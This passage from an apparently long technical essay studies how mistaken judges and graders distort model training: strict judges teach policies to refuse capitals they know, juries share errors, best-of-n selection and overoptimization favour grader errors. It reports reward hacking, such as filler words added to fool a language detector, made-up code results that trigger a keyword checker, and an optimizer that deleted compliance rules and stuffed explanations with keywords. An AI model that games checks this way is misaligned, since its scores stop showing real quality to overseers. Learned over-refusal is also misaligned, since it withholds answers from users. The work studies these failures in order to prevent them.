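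The rewards explain some of this. If a policy treats former states as one kind of question and the grader rejects eleven of twelve correct answers, answering earns about 0.08 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. It's harder to explain why four rejections were enough for Llama, since answering would still earn 0.67 on average with eight of twelve accepted. Including the five former-state questions that Llama didn't get right lowers that average to 8 out of 17, or about 0.47, which may be part of the answer. However, when Yue and Vance tested a rule based only on expected reward, it failed to predict the differences between judges.

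The verdicts on neighboring questions also mattered. One list rejected eight of the twelve answers and two thirds of Llama's correct answers about other capitals. Llama then refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones. Other lists rejected whole types of question but accepted every correct answer about a capital. Policies trained on these lists said "I don't know" to about two thirds or more of the general test questions, but refused at most 2% of those about former-state capitals. The accepted answers about present-day capitals seem to have taught the policy where to stop refusing, much as one verdict on a warm refund reply would have separated the rules in the support example.

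### Where the policy went further than its judge

Yue and Vance also ran the judges on the untrained policies' correct answers to the new questions, so it's possible to compare the two error rates directly. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Judge and cut | Former states: judge rejects | Former states: Llama refuses | Present-day: judge rejects | Present-day: Llama refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
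| Gemma, 35% | 63% | 91% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo, 35% | 84% | 89% | 46% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5, milder | 30% | 42% | 5% | 0% |
| OLMo, milder | 44% | 7% | 11% | 0% |

With the Gemma judge, the error became 1.4 times as frequent on former states and almost disappeared on present-day ones. The judge treated the two groups differently only in degree, but the policy learned something close to a rule. Llama refused 84% of the 69 former-state answers that the Gemma judge would have accepted.

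Some of that refusal is general reluctance to answer, because random rejections alone led to refusals on 43% of the former-state capitals at a similar level of abstention. Training also does not always amplify the error. At the milder cut, the OLMo judge rejected 44% of the former-state answers, but its policies refused only 7%. Qwen2.5 usually refused less of the category than its judge rejected, though at the 35% cut it still refused 31% to 58% of the answers its judge would have accepted.

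### What the usual measurements missed

Both models could still produce most of the capitals they had refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policies trained at the 35% cut gave the right capital for 95% of the former states that Llama had refused and 90% of those Qwen2.5 had refused. Most of these answers matched the ones the models gave before training.

A developer who tracked only accuracy and the overall rate of abstention would probably have missed the loss. Across the three collections, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same level of abstention. The judges changed which questions the policies refused but left the total about the same.

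With the milder cut, Llama refused to name 42% of the former-state capitals it knew under the Qwen3.5 judge and 38% under the Mistral judge, although individual runs varied from 10% to 68%. Its overall figures still look good. With both judges, it abstained on about a quarter of the questions and gave only a third as many wrong answers as it did with the cut at 0.5. It also earned nearly as much reward, measured against the true answers.

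Besides questions about former states, the policies also came to refuse questions of the form "In what country is X?" The judges had rejected many correct training answers to these too. The researchers gave the saved policies 2,569 new questions, mostly about less famous subjects. These included 85 country questions for which Llama had been sure of the answer and right. Policies trained at the 35% cut refused 83% of these 85, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the milder cut, the policies refused no more of them than after random rejections.

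### Five judges with the same doubts

Yue and Vance tested a natural precaution, a majority vote among five judges from different developers, which again accepted 35% of the untrained answers. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the resulting Qwen2.5 and Llama policies refused 85% and 95% of the category, respectively.

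Voting removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but these judges mostly doubted the same answers. On PopQA, when one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A looser jury might have done better. A jury that accepted about as many wrong answers as a single judge at the 50% cut would have rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen2.5 and four for Llama, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

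Shared mistakes among judges are common on other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the standard. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide the same information with

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the main test right and its best member 71.8%. On two other tests the best member beat the panel.

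Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. If every judge on a panel has learned from the same overseer's corrections, those examples have to come from someone other than that overseer.

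### Why refusing was the easy way out

Consistent false rejections don't always reduce a model's ability. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese. Another kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with an accurate checker.

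These models could escape the rejection by changing how they wrote the answer. A model that has to name the capital of the Roman Empire can't do that, because the grader rejects "Rome" itself. In Yue and Vance's setup, it can score higher only by answering "I don't know". The training method compares eight attempts at the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If all eight attempts are "Rome", they all score 0 and the model learns nothing, but if one is "I don't know", it scores 0.5 and refusing becomes more likely. Egashira and colleagues similarly note that rejecting every answer in a domain leaves a model with no useful signal there, though their task gave no reward for declining to answer.

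An earlier experiment suggests how a few examples can determine a model's behavior on many others. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) taught a Llama 2 model to say "I don't know" only on the training questions it found hard. The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they spread the same number of "I don't know" labels randomly over the training questions, the model's refusals no longer depended on familiarity.

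They found the same pattern in reward models. A reward model tended to score any unfamiliar answer as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in its training were correct, and as wrong if they were all wrong. Familiarity can't fully explain the lost capitals, since Llama had given many of them correctly in every attempt. But a reward model built from one overseer's corrections could have the same weakness, giving low scores to unusual cases in general if the few the overseer saw were all bad.

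Something similar has happened with human annotators and open-ended requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model that refused every harmless request in its safety evaluation. Annotators had rated several responses to each request in the training data, but the responses to harmless requests too rarely included a refusal with a low rating. The reward model ended up scoring refusals almost as high as helpful responses. Safety data made up only 1% of its training data.

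The researchers fixed the problem by adding a badly rated refusal to the data for every harmless request. A second model then refused about 15% of the harmless requests in a human evaluation, many of which were written to resemble harmful ones. The annotators had seen too few examples of one kind of bad response, though their ratings weren't wrong. A single overseer who reviews a few dozen outputs could easily see none.

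Mu and colleagues also mention a mistake that was systematic. Some annotators preferred responses to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. Mu and colleagues don't say how far this preference spread in a trained model.

### From hand-set verdicts to one person's mistake

The hand-set verdicts resemble a person's consistent mistake because they are wrong in the same way on one recognizable kind of case, while the verdicts on everything else stay the same. The overseer with the mistaken 14-day refund limit would produce this pattern. The experiment also changes only the mistake, which would be very hard to do with a real person.

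The graders with hand-set verdicts only looked up answers to the training questions, so there was no reward model to extrapolate from those verdicts. The mistake spread only through the policy's own generalization. With a real overseer, it could also spread in the reward model before the policy extended it further.

The twelve verdicts covered more attempts than twelve corrections from a person normally would. Each training question came up about five times, with eight attempts each time, so the grader applied its twelve verdicts to nearly 500 attempts. It could reuse them because "Rome" is the same answer every time. A support reply is worded differently at each attempt, so someone or something has to decide whether the old verdict still applies.

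The experiment also used short factual answers from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A penalty kept the policies close to their original behavior, and most versions had only a few runs. Judges' rejections spread more weakly in three smaller models.

Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to open-ended requests. They had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. The judges' rejections of harmless responses weren't concentrated in any category, so there was no blind spot to pass on, and the researchers didn't train a policy. It is therefore still unknown whether a model that writes letters or gives advice can lose a category in the same way.

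### Counting rejections by kind

Yue and Vance recommend checking for blind spots both before and after training. In their setting the check works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained model each training question many times, and keep the answers that it gives almost every time. They used answers that appeared in at least 31 of 32 attempts. A sample that someone has checked for correctness also works.
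2. Run the judge on these answers, with the same cut that it will use in training.
3. Sort the questions by kind and count the rejections in each. If the judge rejects most of one kind, the policy is likely to stop answering it.
4. After training, take new questions that the untrained model answered correctly and count how many of each kind the trained policy refuses.

The first count doesn't require labels, because answers that a model repeats this consistently are mostly right (about 90% in this study). The four judges rejected 75% of consistent answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% of consistent answers overall.

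The count was only moderately reliable as a forecast. For Llama, its ranking of ten kinds of question had a correlation of 0.65 with how often the policies later refused them at the 35% cut, but only 0.14 at the milder cut. The developer therefore still needs to do the count after training, especially with a milder cut.

The choice of question kinds also matters. Questions about capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds, 18%, because most were about familiar countries. The fresh capital questions were mostly about obscure places and former states, and the policies refused to answer 87% of the ones Llama had been sure of.

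An overall rejection rate can hide an overseer's mistake in the same way. Suppose a judge has learned the overseer's mistaken 14-day limit, and a developer tests it on 40 correct replies that promise refunds, 30 for purchases up to 14 days old and 10 for purchases 15 to 30 days old. If the judge rejects only the replies about the older purchases, its overall rejection rate is 25%, which might not look alarming. Splitting the replies by purchase age shows a rate of 0% for the first group and 100% for the second.

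## What optimization does to a wrong label

A wrong label can remove a correct behavior even when no model's weights change. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports how this happened in a system that reviewed contracts. A language model (the agent) looked for clauses that broke compliance rules. A judge compared its findings with labels based on human reviewers' decisions. An optimizer, also a language model, kept rewriting the agent's prompt to raise its score. The damage took five steps:

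1. Software turned the reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string of text. When the string was missing, it recorded "compliant", even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.
2. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the software labeled it compliant.
3. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm.
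4. The optimizer treated the correct report as the failure it had to fix.
5. It deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt. The agent then agreed better with the labels, so its score rose.

The bad label alone would have produced one wrong grade, but optimizing against it removed rules that the agent needed for every later agreement. Deleting these tax rules could raise the score only if few other test cases depended on them. Most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so a single label could move the pass rate by more than five percentage points. An overseer who supplies a few dozen corrections gives an optimizer just as little evidence against any one mistake.

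Wahi's later system re-tests the agent after each change and reverses any change that lowers the score. This check reversed six changes that an AI reviewer had approved, but it couldn't have restored the tax rules, because deleting them raised the score. Comparing the labels with the reviewers' written comments would have been more likely to prevent the deletion.

The optimizer also found an error it had not been given, in a judge that graded the agent's explanations. The judge gave too much credit for certain keywords, so the optimizer instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding violations. These are one engineer's observations of private systems that all ran on one family of models, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

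### Choosing the best of 100 answers

Best-of-n also favors errors, even though it involves no rewriting. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55.

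Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that score is real. With both averages at zero, it is

E[true value | score = s] = s · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

When true value and error have equal variances, each makes up half of the winning score, about 1.77. The errors average zero across the 100 candidates, but the winner's error tends to be positive because choosing the highest score favors candidates with positive errors.

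Random error of this kind makes selection less effective but doesn't reverse its benefit. Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 would raise the winner's average true value from 1.77 to 2.72. Averaging several scores also helps if their errors are independent. Averaging four cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the average true value of the best of 100 to 2.24. But running the same reward model four times usually repeats the same error, so the extra scores have to come from new verdicts or from reward models that make different mistakes.

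The next case has no random error, but one kind of answer, which makes up 10 of the 100 candidates, gets a fixed bonus of 2. The best of those ten averages 1.54 before the bonus and 3.54 after it, while the best of the other 90 averages 2.47. Integrating over both distributions gives the favored kind a 93% chance of having the highest score.

| What the score measures | Winner's average true value | Winners from the favored tenth |
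|---|---|---|
| True value only | 2.51 | 10% |
| True value plus random error | 1.77 | 10% |
| True value plus a bonus of 2 for one kind | 1.70 | 93% |

The random error and the bonus lower average quality by almost the same amount, but they would have very different effects on a policy trained to imitate the winners. Nearly all the winners chosen with the bonus share a feature, which the policy can learn to produce every time, while those chosen with random error have little in common except that they tend to be good.

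Asking the overseer to judge the winners again would expose the random error, but not a bonus caused by the overseer's own mistake, such as the 14-day refund limit.

### When harder selection makes the answers worse

In this arithmetic, choosing from more candidates always helps at least a little. Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that with real reward models, optimizing harder can hurt. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its preferences. As they optimized harder against a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell, an effect called overoptimization.

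They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the new policy produces the same outputs as the original with the same probabilities and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they fitted these curves to the true reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

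α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and the fitted curve correctly predicted the results of a later test with up to 60,000.

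Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because the formula for the winner's true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame unfamiliar outputs. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and optimization might then produce answers far longer than any the reward model was trained on. The reward model would have to extrapolate even though the prompts haven't changed.

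"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That figure comes from GPT-3-era models and doesn't apply to personal reward models that start from other people's choices. Still, it is a reason to ask how far a model can be optimized against a small set of corrections.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain:

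gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values, and p is the chance that a given answer is a candidate for the new prompt. If p is 1, the data limit the gain to 2.9σ with 30 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. If p is 0.01, these limits fall to 1.0σ and 4.2σ. Irrelevant corrections therefore hurt a small collection much more than a large one, which is a problem for extrapolating from one overseer.

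The proof assumes that each answer's value is unrelated to every other's, so a comparison provides no information about unjudged answers. Real reward models generalize between similar answers, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to them. But when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a larger model, a curve of the same general shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They recommend letting K grow with log(pM). For best-of-n, that means n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Thirty relevant corrections might justify choosing from dozens of answers, but probably not from thousands.

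### Random flips in AlpacaFarm

Random mistakes in the verdicts can also cause overoptimization. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which language models stood in for human annotators. They wanted it to reproduce the rise and fall they saw when they trained on real human choices. Neither a single GPT-4 annotator nor a pool of 13 different simulated annotators reproduced it. In both cases, picking from more answers kept improving the results.

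The decline appeared when the researchers flipped verdicts at random. They tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that caused overoptimization. The effect was strongest when they also used the pool of 13, but the flips accounted for most of it.

A flip probably stops being random once a reward model has learned from it, which would explain the apparent conflict with the arithmetic, in which random error never makes harder selection counterproductive. The overseer might approve a rude reply by accident and reject the next one, but a reward model trained on the first verdict may overrate similar replies every time it scores them. With enough verdicts, most flips cancel out before they shape the scores. The rest become fixed errors that best-of-n can select for.

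Dubois and colleagues had preferences on 10,000 instructions, so 25% isn't a safe limit for an overseer with 30 corrections.

The researchers also had people compare the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Training on the noisy simulated verdicts gave a win rate of 43%, no better than the 44% before this training. Verdicts from the single GPT-4 annotator gave 50%, and human verdicts gave 55%. Consistency seems to have helped, although the noisy verdicts also came from a more varied pool. A consistent overseer may have the same advantage if their consistent mistakes are tolerable.

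### Errors that a policy can't learn to trigger

Random mistakes usually do less harm when no reward model learns from them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker compares each answer with an answer key or runs a program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

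Suppose a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, regardless of what the answers contain. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If both error rates are 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.6. Training still favors right answers, but the signal is weaker. When J is 0 there is no signal, and when J is negative training favors wrong answers.

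In one experiment in the review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of math questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J would be 0.4, so the formula leaves out something important about the policy. Random errors can also lower the final result when training has a fixed length or a penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this tolerance for wrong rewards may be less general than it looks.

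The formula also requires that the errors don't depend on the answer. If they do, the policy can change the error rate by changing which answers it gives.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested this by making their arithmetic checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly kept its correct reasoning. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate.

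Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = the average of A\*(y) over all outputs y that contain t,

where A\*(y) measures how much better or worse an output truly is than the model's other attempts at the same question. If outputs containing the word tend to be better than average, training raises accuracy until nearly every output contains the word. Every output then earns full reward, and the model has nothing more to learn from. If those outputs tend to be worse and are common from the start, training favors them and accuracy collapses. If they are worse but rare, they usually fade before they do damage.

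An overseer's habits could work the same way. Suppose the overseer approves any reply that opens with an apology. If the policy's apologetic drafts usually also solve the customer's problem, training will improve the replies for a while and then stall. If there are many such drafts and most don't solve the problem, training will produce more replies that apologize without solving it.

A checker with a lower overall error rate can still give worse results. In another test, Egashira and colleagues first used a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, then made it accept only those on one side. The second version started with fewer errors but gave worse results, presumably because all the remaining errors pushed the model in the same direction.

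Using an accurate checker on one training step in ten mostly restored progress where accuracy had stalled. Where accuracy had collapsed, the accurate checker was needed on every second step. The model usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

An answer key can also reward mistakes that a model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, revisited a claim that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. The earlier researchers had taken their wrong answers from the same Qwen math model they then trained. Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of these "wrong" answers were right. After they removed those and trained on the rest, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct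 answers.

During training, the model earned much more reward from the wrong answers than from the correct ones, because it already tended to give the wrong ones. This is a serious risk when an overseer reviews outputs drafted by the policy. If the overseer shares one of the policy's misconceptions, the policy can earn reward for the mistake without having to discover anything new.

"Destructive" is a strong word for the lower error rates, though. With 10% wrong answers, the loss averaged about 1.5 points. Replacing every answer in the key with random numbers did far more damage than replacing them all with the model's own mistakes, and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. Random errors can average out only around a correct signal, and that test had none.

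Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes, checking 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and correcting 372 (62%) of them. Five large models trained on the original examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for noise did not consistently recover the loss. However, the mistakes were not one overseer's, and the error rate was very high.

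Gupta and Joshi explain that these results differ from the ones that found noise mostly harmless because the studies used different kinds of noise. Random flips weaken the signal for every answer, while a wrong answer key consistently rewards particular answers. The damage from a wrong key depends on whether the model can reach those answers and what it gives up to do so.

### Reward errors that are harmless or even helpful

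Some errors don't hurt a policy at all. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved this for policy gradient methods, which make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below. In their simplest case, each answer has a number, called a logit, that determines its probability, and the logit changes at the rate

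π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward. An answer that the policy rarely gives has little influence, even with a large reward.

This can trap a policy on mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. The policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so the average reward is −0.80. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018, but the mediocre one's grows at 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and may take a very long time to switch to the best one.

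If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The mediocre answer's logit starts to shrink slightly, the best answer's grows at about 0.020, and the policy goes directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough.

They found a similar effect in a real language model, a small Qwen model. They gave it prompts with two requirements and rewarded it with half a point for each one it met. When one requirement was noticeably easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. An overseer who unfairly rejects passable replies might therefore help a policy improve, as long as the policy sometimes writes good ones. The same harshness does damage when the overseer rejects the best answers available,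 as happened with the former-state capitals.

A wrong score is harmless if it is still below the policy's average and the answer isn't one of the best, because the policy would generally move away from that answer anyway. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also harmless.

The proofs assume a single prompt, a very simple policy and exactly calculated updates. To test the idea in practice, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and modified the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors likely to be harmless. The new measure was usually a better predictor of improvement from training than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a developer can't yet rely on it to decide which of an overseer's mistakes are safe to leave in.

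Whether an error helps also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n with perfect scores already picks the best available answer, so no error can improve its choice, and underrating a mediocre answer only hurts when none of the other candidates is better. An error on a rare answer is more likely to do harm as n grows. If the overseer's mistake affects one draft in a thousand, at least one such draft has a 1% chance of appearing among ten candidates, but a 63% chance among a thousand. If one appears and the mistake raises its score enough, best-of-n will pick it.

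## When a model judges better than the person who taught it

Although optimization can make a rare mistake common, a model can also make fewer mistakes than the person whose verdicts it learned from. Psychologists showed this decades before anyone trained a reward model. They used "bootstrapping" to mean replacing a judge with a model of that judge, which is unrelated to the statistical technique of resampling data.

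### Statistical models of 29 clinicians

In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg looked for a way to improve professional judgments without knowing which of them were right. He used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality test. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed about half of the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic.

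For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that clinician's ratings. He used the diagnoses only afterwards, to check whether the clinician or the model was more accurate.

On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' ratings correlated 0.31. The gain is small, but 25 of the 29 models beat the clinician they were copying. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

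Goldberg explains that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distractions lead the same person to rate identical scores differently, while a formula always rates them the same. The model keeps the clinician's policy, meaning the weight the clinician usually gives each score, and drops the inconsistency.

It also drops anything the clinician knows that a weighted sum can't express, such as a combination of scores that matters only when both are high. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

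clinician's accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and G measures how closely the clinician's model agrees with that sum. Rₛ measures how well the clinician's model predicts the clinician's ratings. C measures whether the part of the ratings the model misses contains useful knowledge. The model's accuracy is G · Rₑ, which is what remains if Rₛ is 1.

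The averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Perfect consistency raised accuracy by 0.31 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and losing the clinicians' extra knowledge lowered it by 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. The clinicians knew something that the formula left out, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by slightly more than that knowledge added.

A poor judge still produces a poor model. The least accurate clinician's judgments correlated 0.14 with the diagnoses, and the model of that clinician reached only 0.16. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that a model of judges will contain any misconception they share about which information matters.

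A model's consistency can make the effect of an overseer's misconception slightly worse. Suppose the overseer who believes in the 14-day refund limit rejects nine out of ten correct promises of a later refund and approves the tenth through inattention. A model that learns the overseer's rule but not the lapses in attention will reject all ten.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than modeling one of them. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. A model of the average did no better, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A company that can afford several overseers might therefore get more accurate judgments by averaging theirs, though it would also lose each person's individual tastes.

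### How much of the policy matters

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes questioned whether the models succeeded by capturing the judges' policies. He and Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 models with random weights for each of five tasks. They fixed only the sign of each weight, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They also tried weighting every variable equally. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

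| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

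Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better, so the judges' exact weights added little on these tasks. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which factors to look at and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' descriptions did.

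This makes bootstrapping less reassuring for reward models. The psychologists gave their models a short list of relevant variables, whereas a reward model has to learn which variables matter. In the example of the twenty support replies, it might give weight to whether a reply is about refunds when the overseer cared only about curtness, and being consistent would not correct that error.

Dawes knew of one published case in which models failed to outperform the people they were modeled on, and it shows how much the choice of variables matters. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, based on five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios before fitting the models, 72% of the models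 were more accurate than the officers they were modeled on.

Later reviews found that bootstrapping usually helps, but not by much. Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The models were more accurate on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain averaged 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but the margins of error overlap and the researchers don't consider this clear evidence of a difference.

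*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), a larger meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, covered 249 task environments from 86 papers. A working version of the paper reports an average gain of 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts use knowledge that a weighted sum can't capture. They also found larger gains when the judge is less consistent and the outcome is more predictable. A company that picks a consistent expert as its overseer, as Honeycomb did, should therefore expect little benefit from this kind of model.

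A weighted sum of 11 scores leaves out a clinician's occasional mistakes because it is too simple to reproduce them. A large neural network used as a reward model can represent much more of an expert's knowledge, but it can also memorize the overseer's mistakes, so something other than simplicity has to prevent it from copying them. Goldberg tested his models on patients from the same hospitals, so his results don't show what happens on unfamiliar cases.

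### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

Knowledge from pretraining could help a model judge better than the person who taught it. In weak-to-strong generalization, a developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one, and the strong model ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a way to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels.

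They measured success by how much of the gap between two models the student closed:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the larger model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) summarizes the best-known result, in which a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap. On ordinary language tasks, plain fine-tuning recovered about half. But on reward modeling, which meant predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, students typically recovered only about a tenth. With the same teacher and ceiling as above, a tenth would mean a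 score of 62%.

The reward-modeling result is the closest to learning from an overseer, and it is much less encouraging. One possible reason is that a pretrained model already represents which answer to a factual question is true more clearly than it represents what a particular group of raters likes. These results come from older models, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

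### Why disagreeing with the teacher can help

It seems odd that a model trained to imitate its teacher could beat it. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, describe a family of proofs that explain this with an inequality:

student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's after training, and ε is a remainder that depends on how the student learned. The student improves on the teacher by at least the misfit minus ε.

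Suppose a support reply's quality depends only on its tone, so every warm reply deserves a 6 and every curt one a 3. An overseer scores four replies, and two student models learn from those scores. One can use only tone, while the other can use tone and subject, adding a fixed number of points for each.

| Reply | Deserved | Overseer | Student using tone | Student using tone and subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
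| Warm, about a delivery | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Warm, about a password | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Curt, about a delivery | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Curt, about a password | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The overseer's average squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. The student using tone gives each reply the average of the overseer's scores for that tone, which reduces the error to (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The average squared difference between this student and the overseer is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, which equals the reduction in error, so ε is zero.

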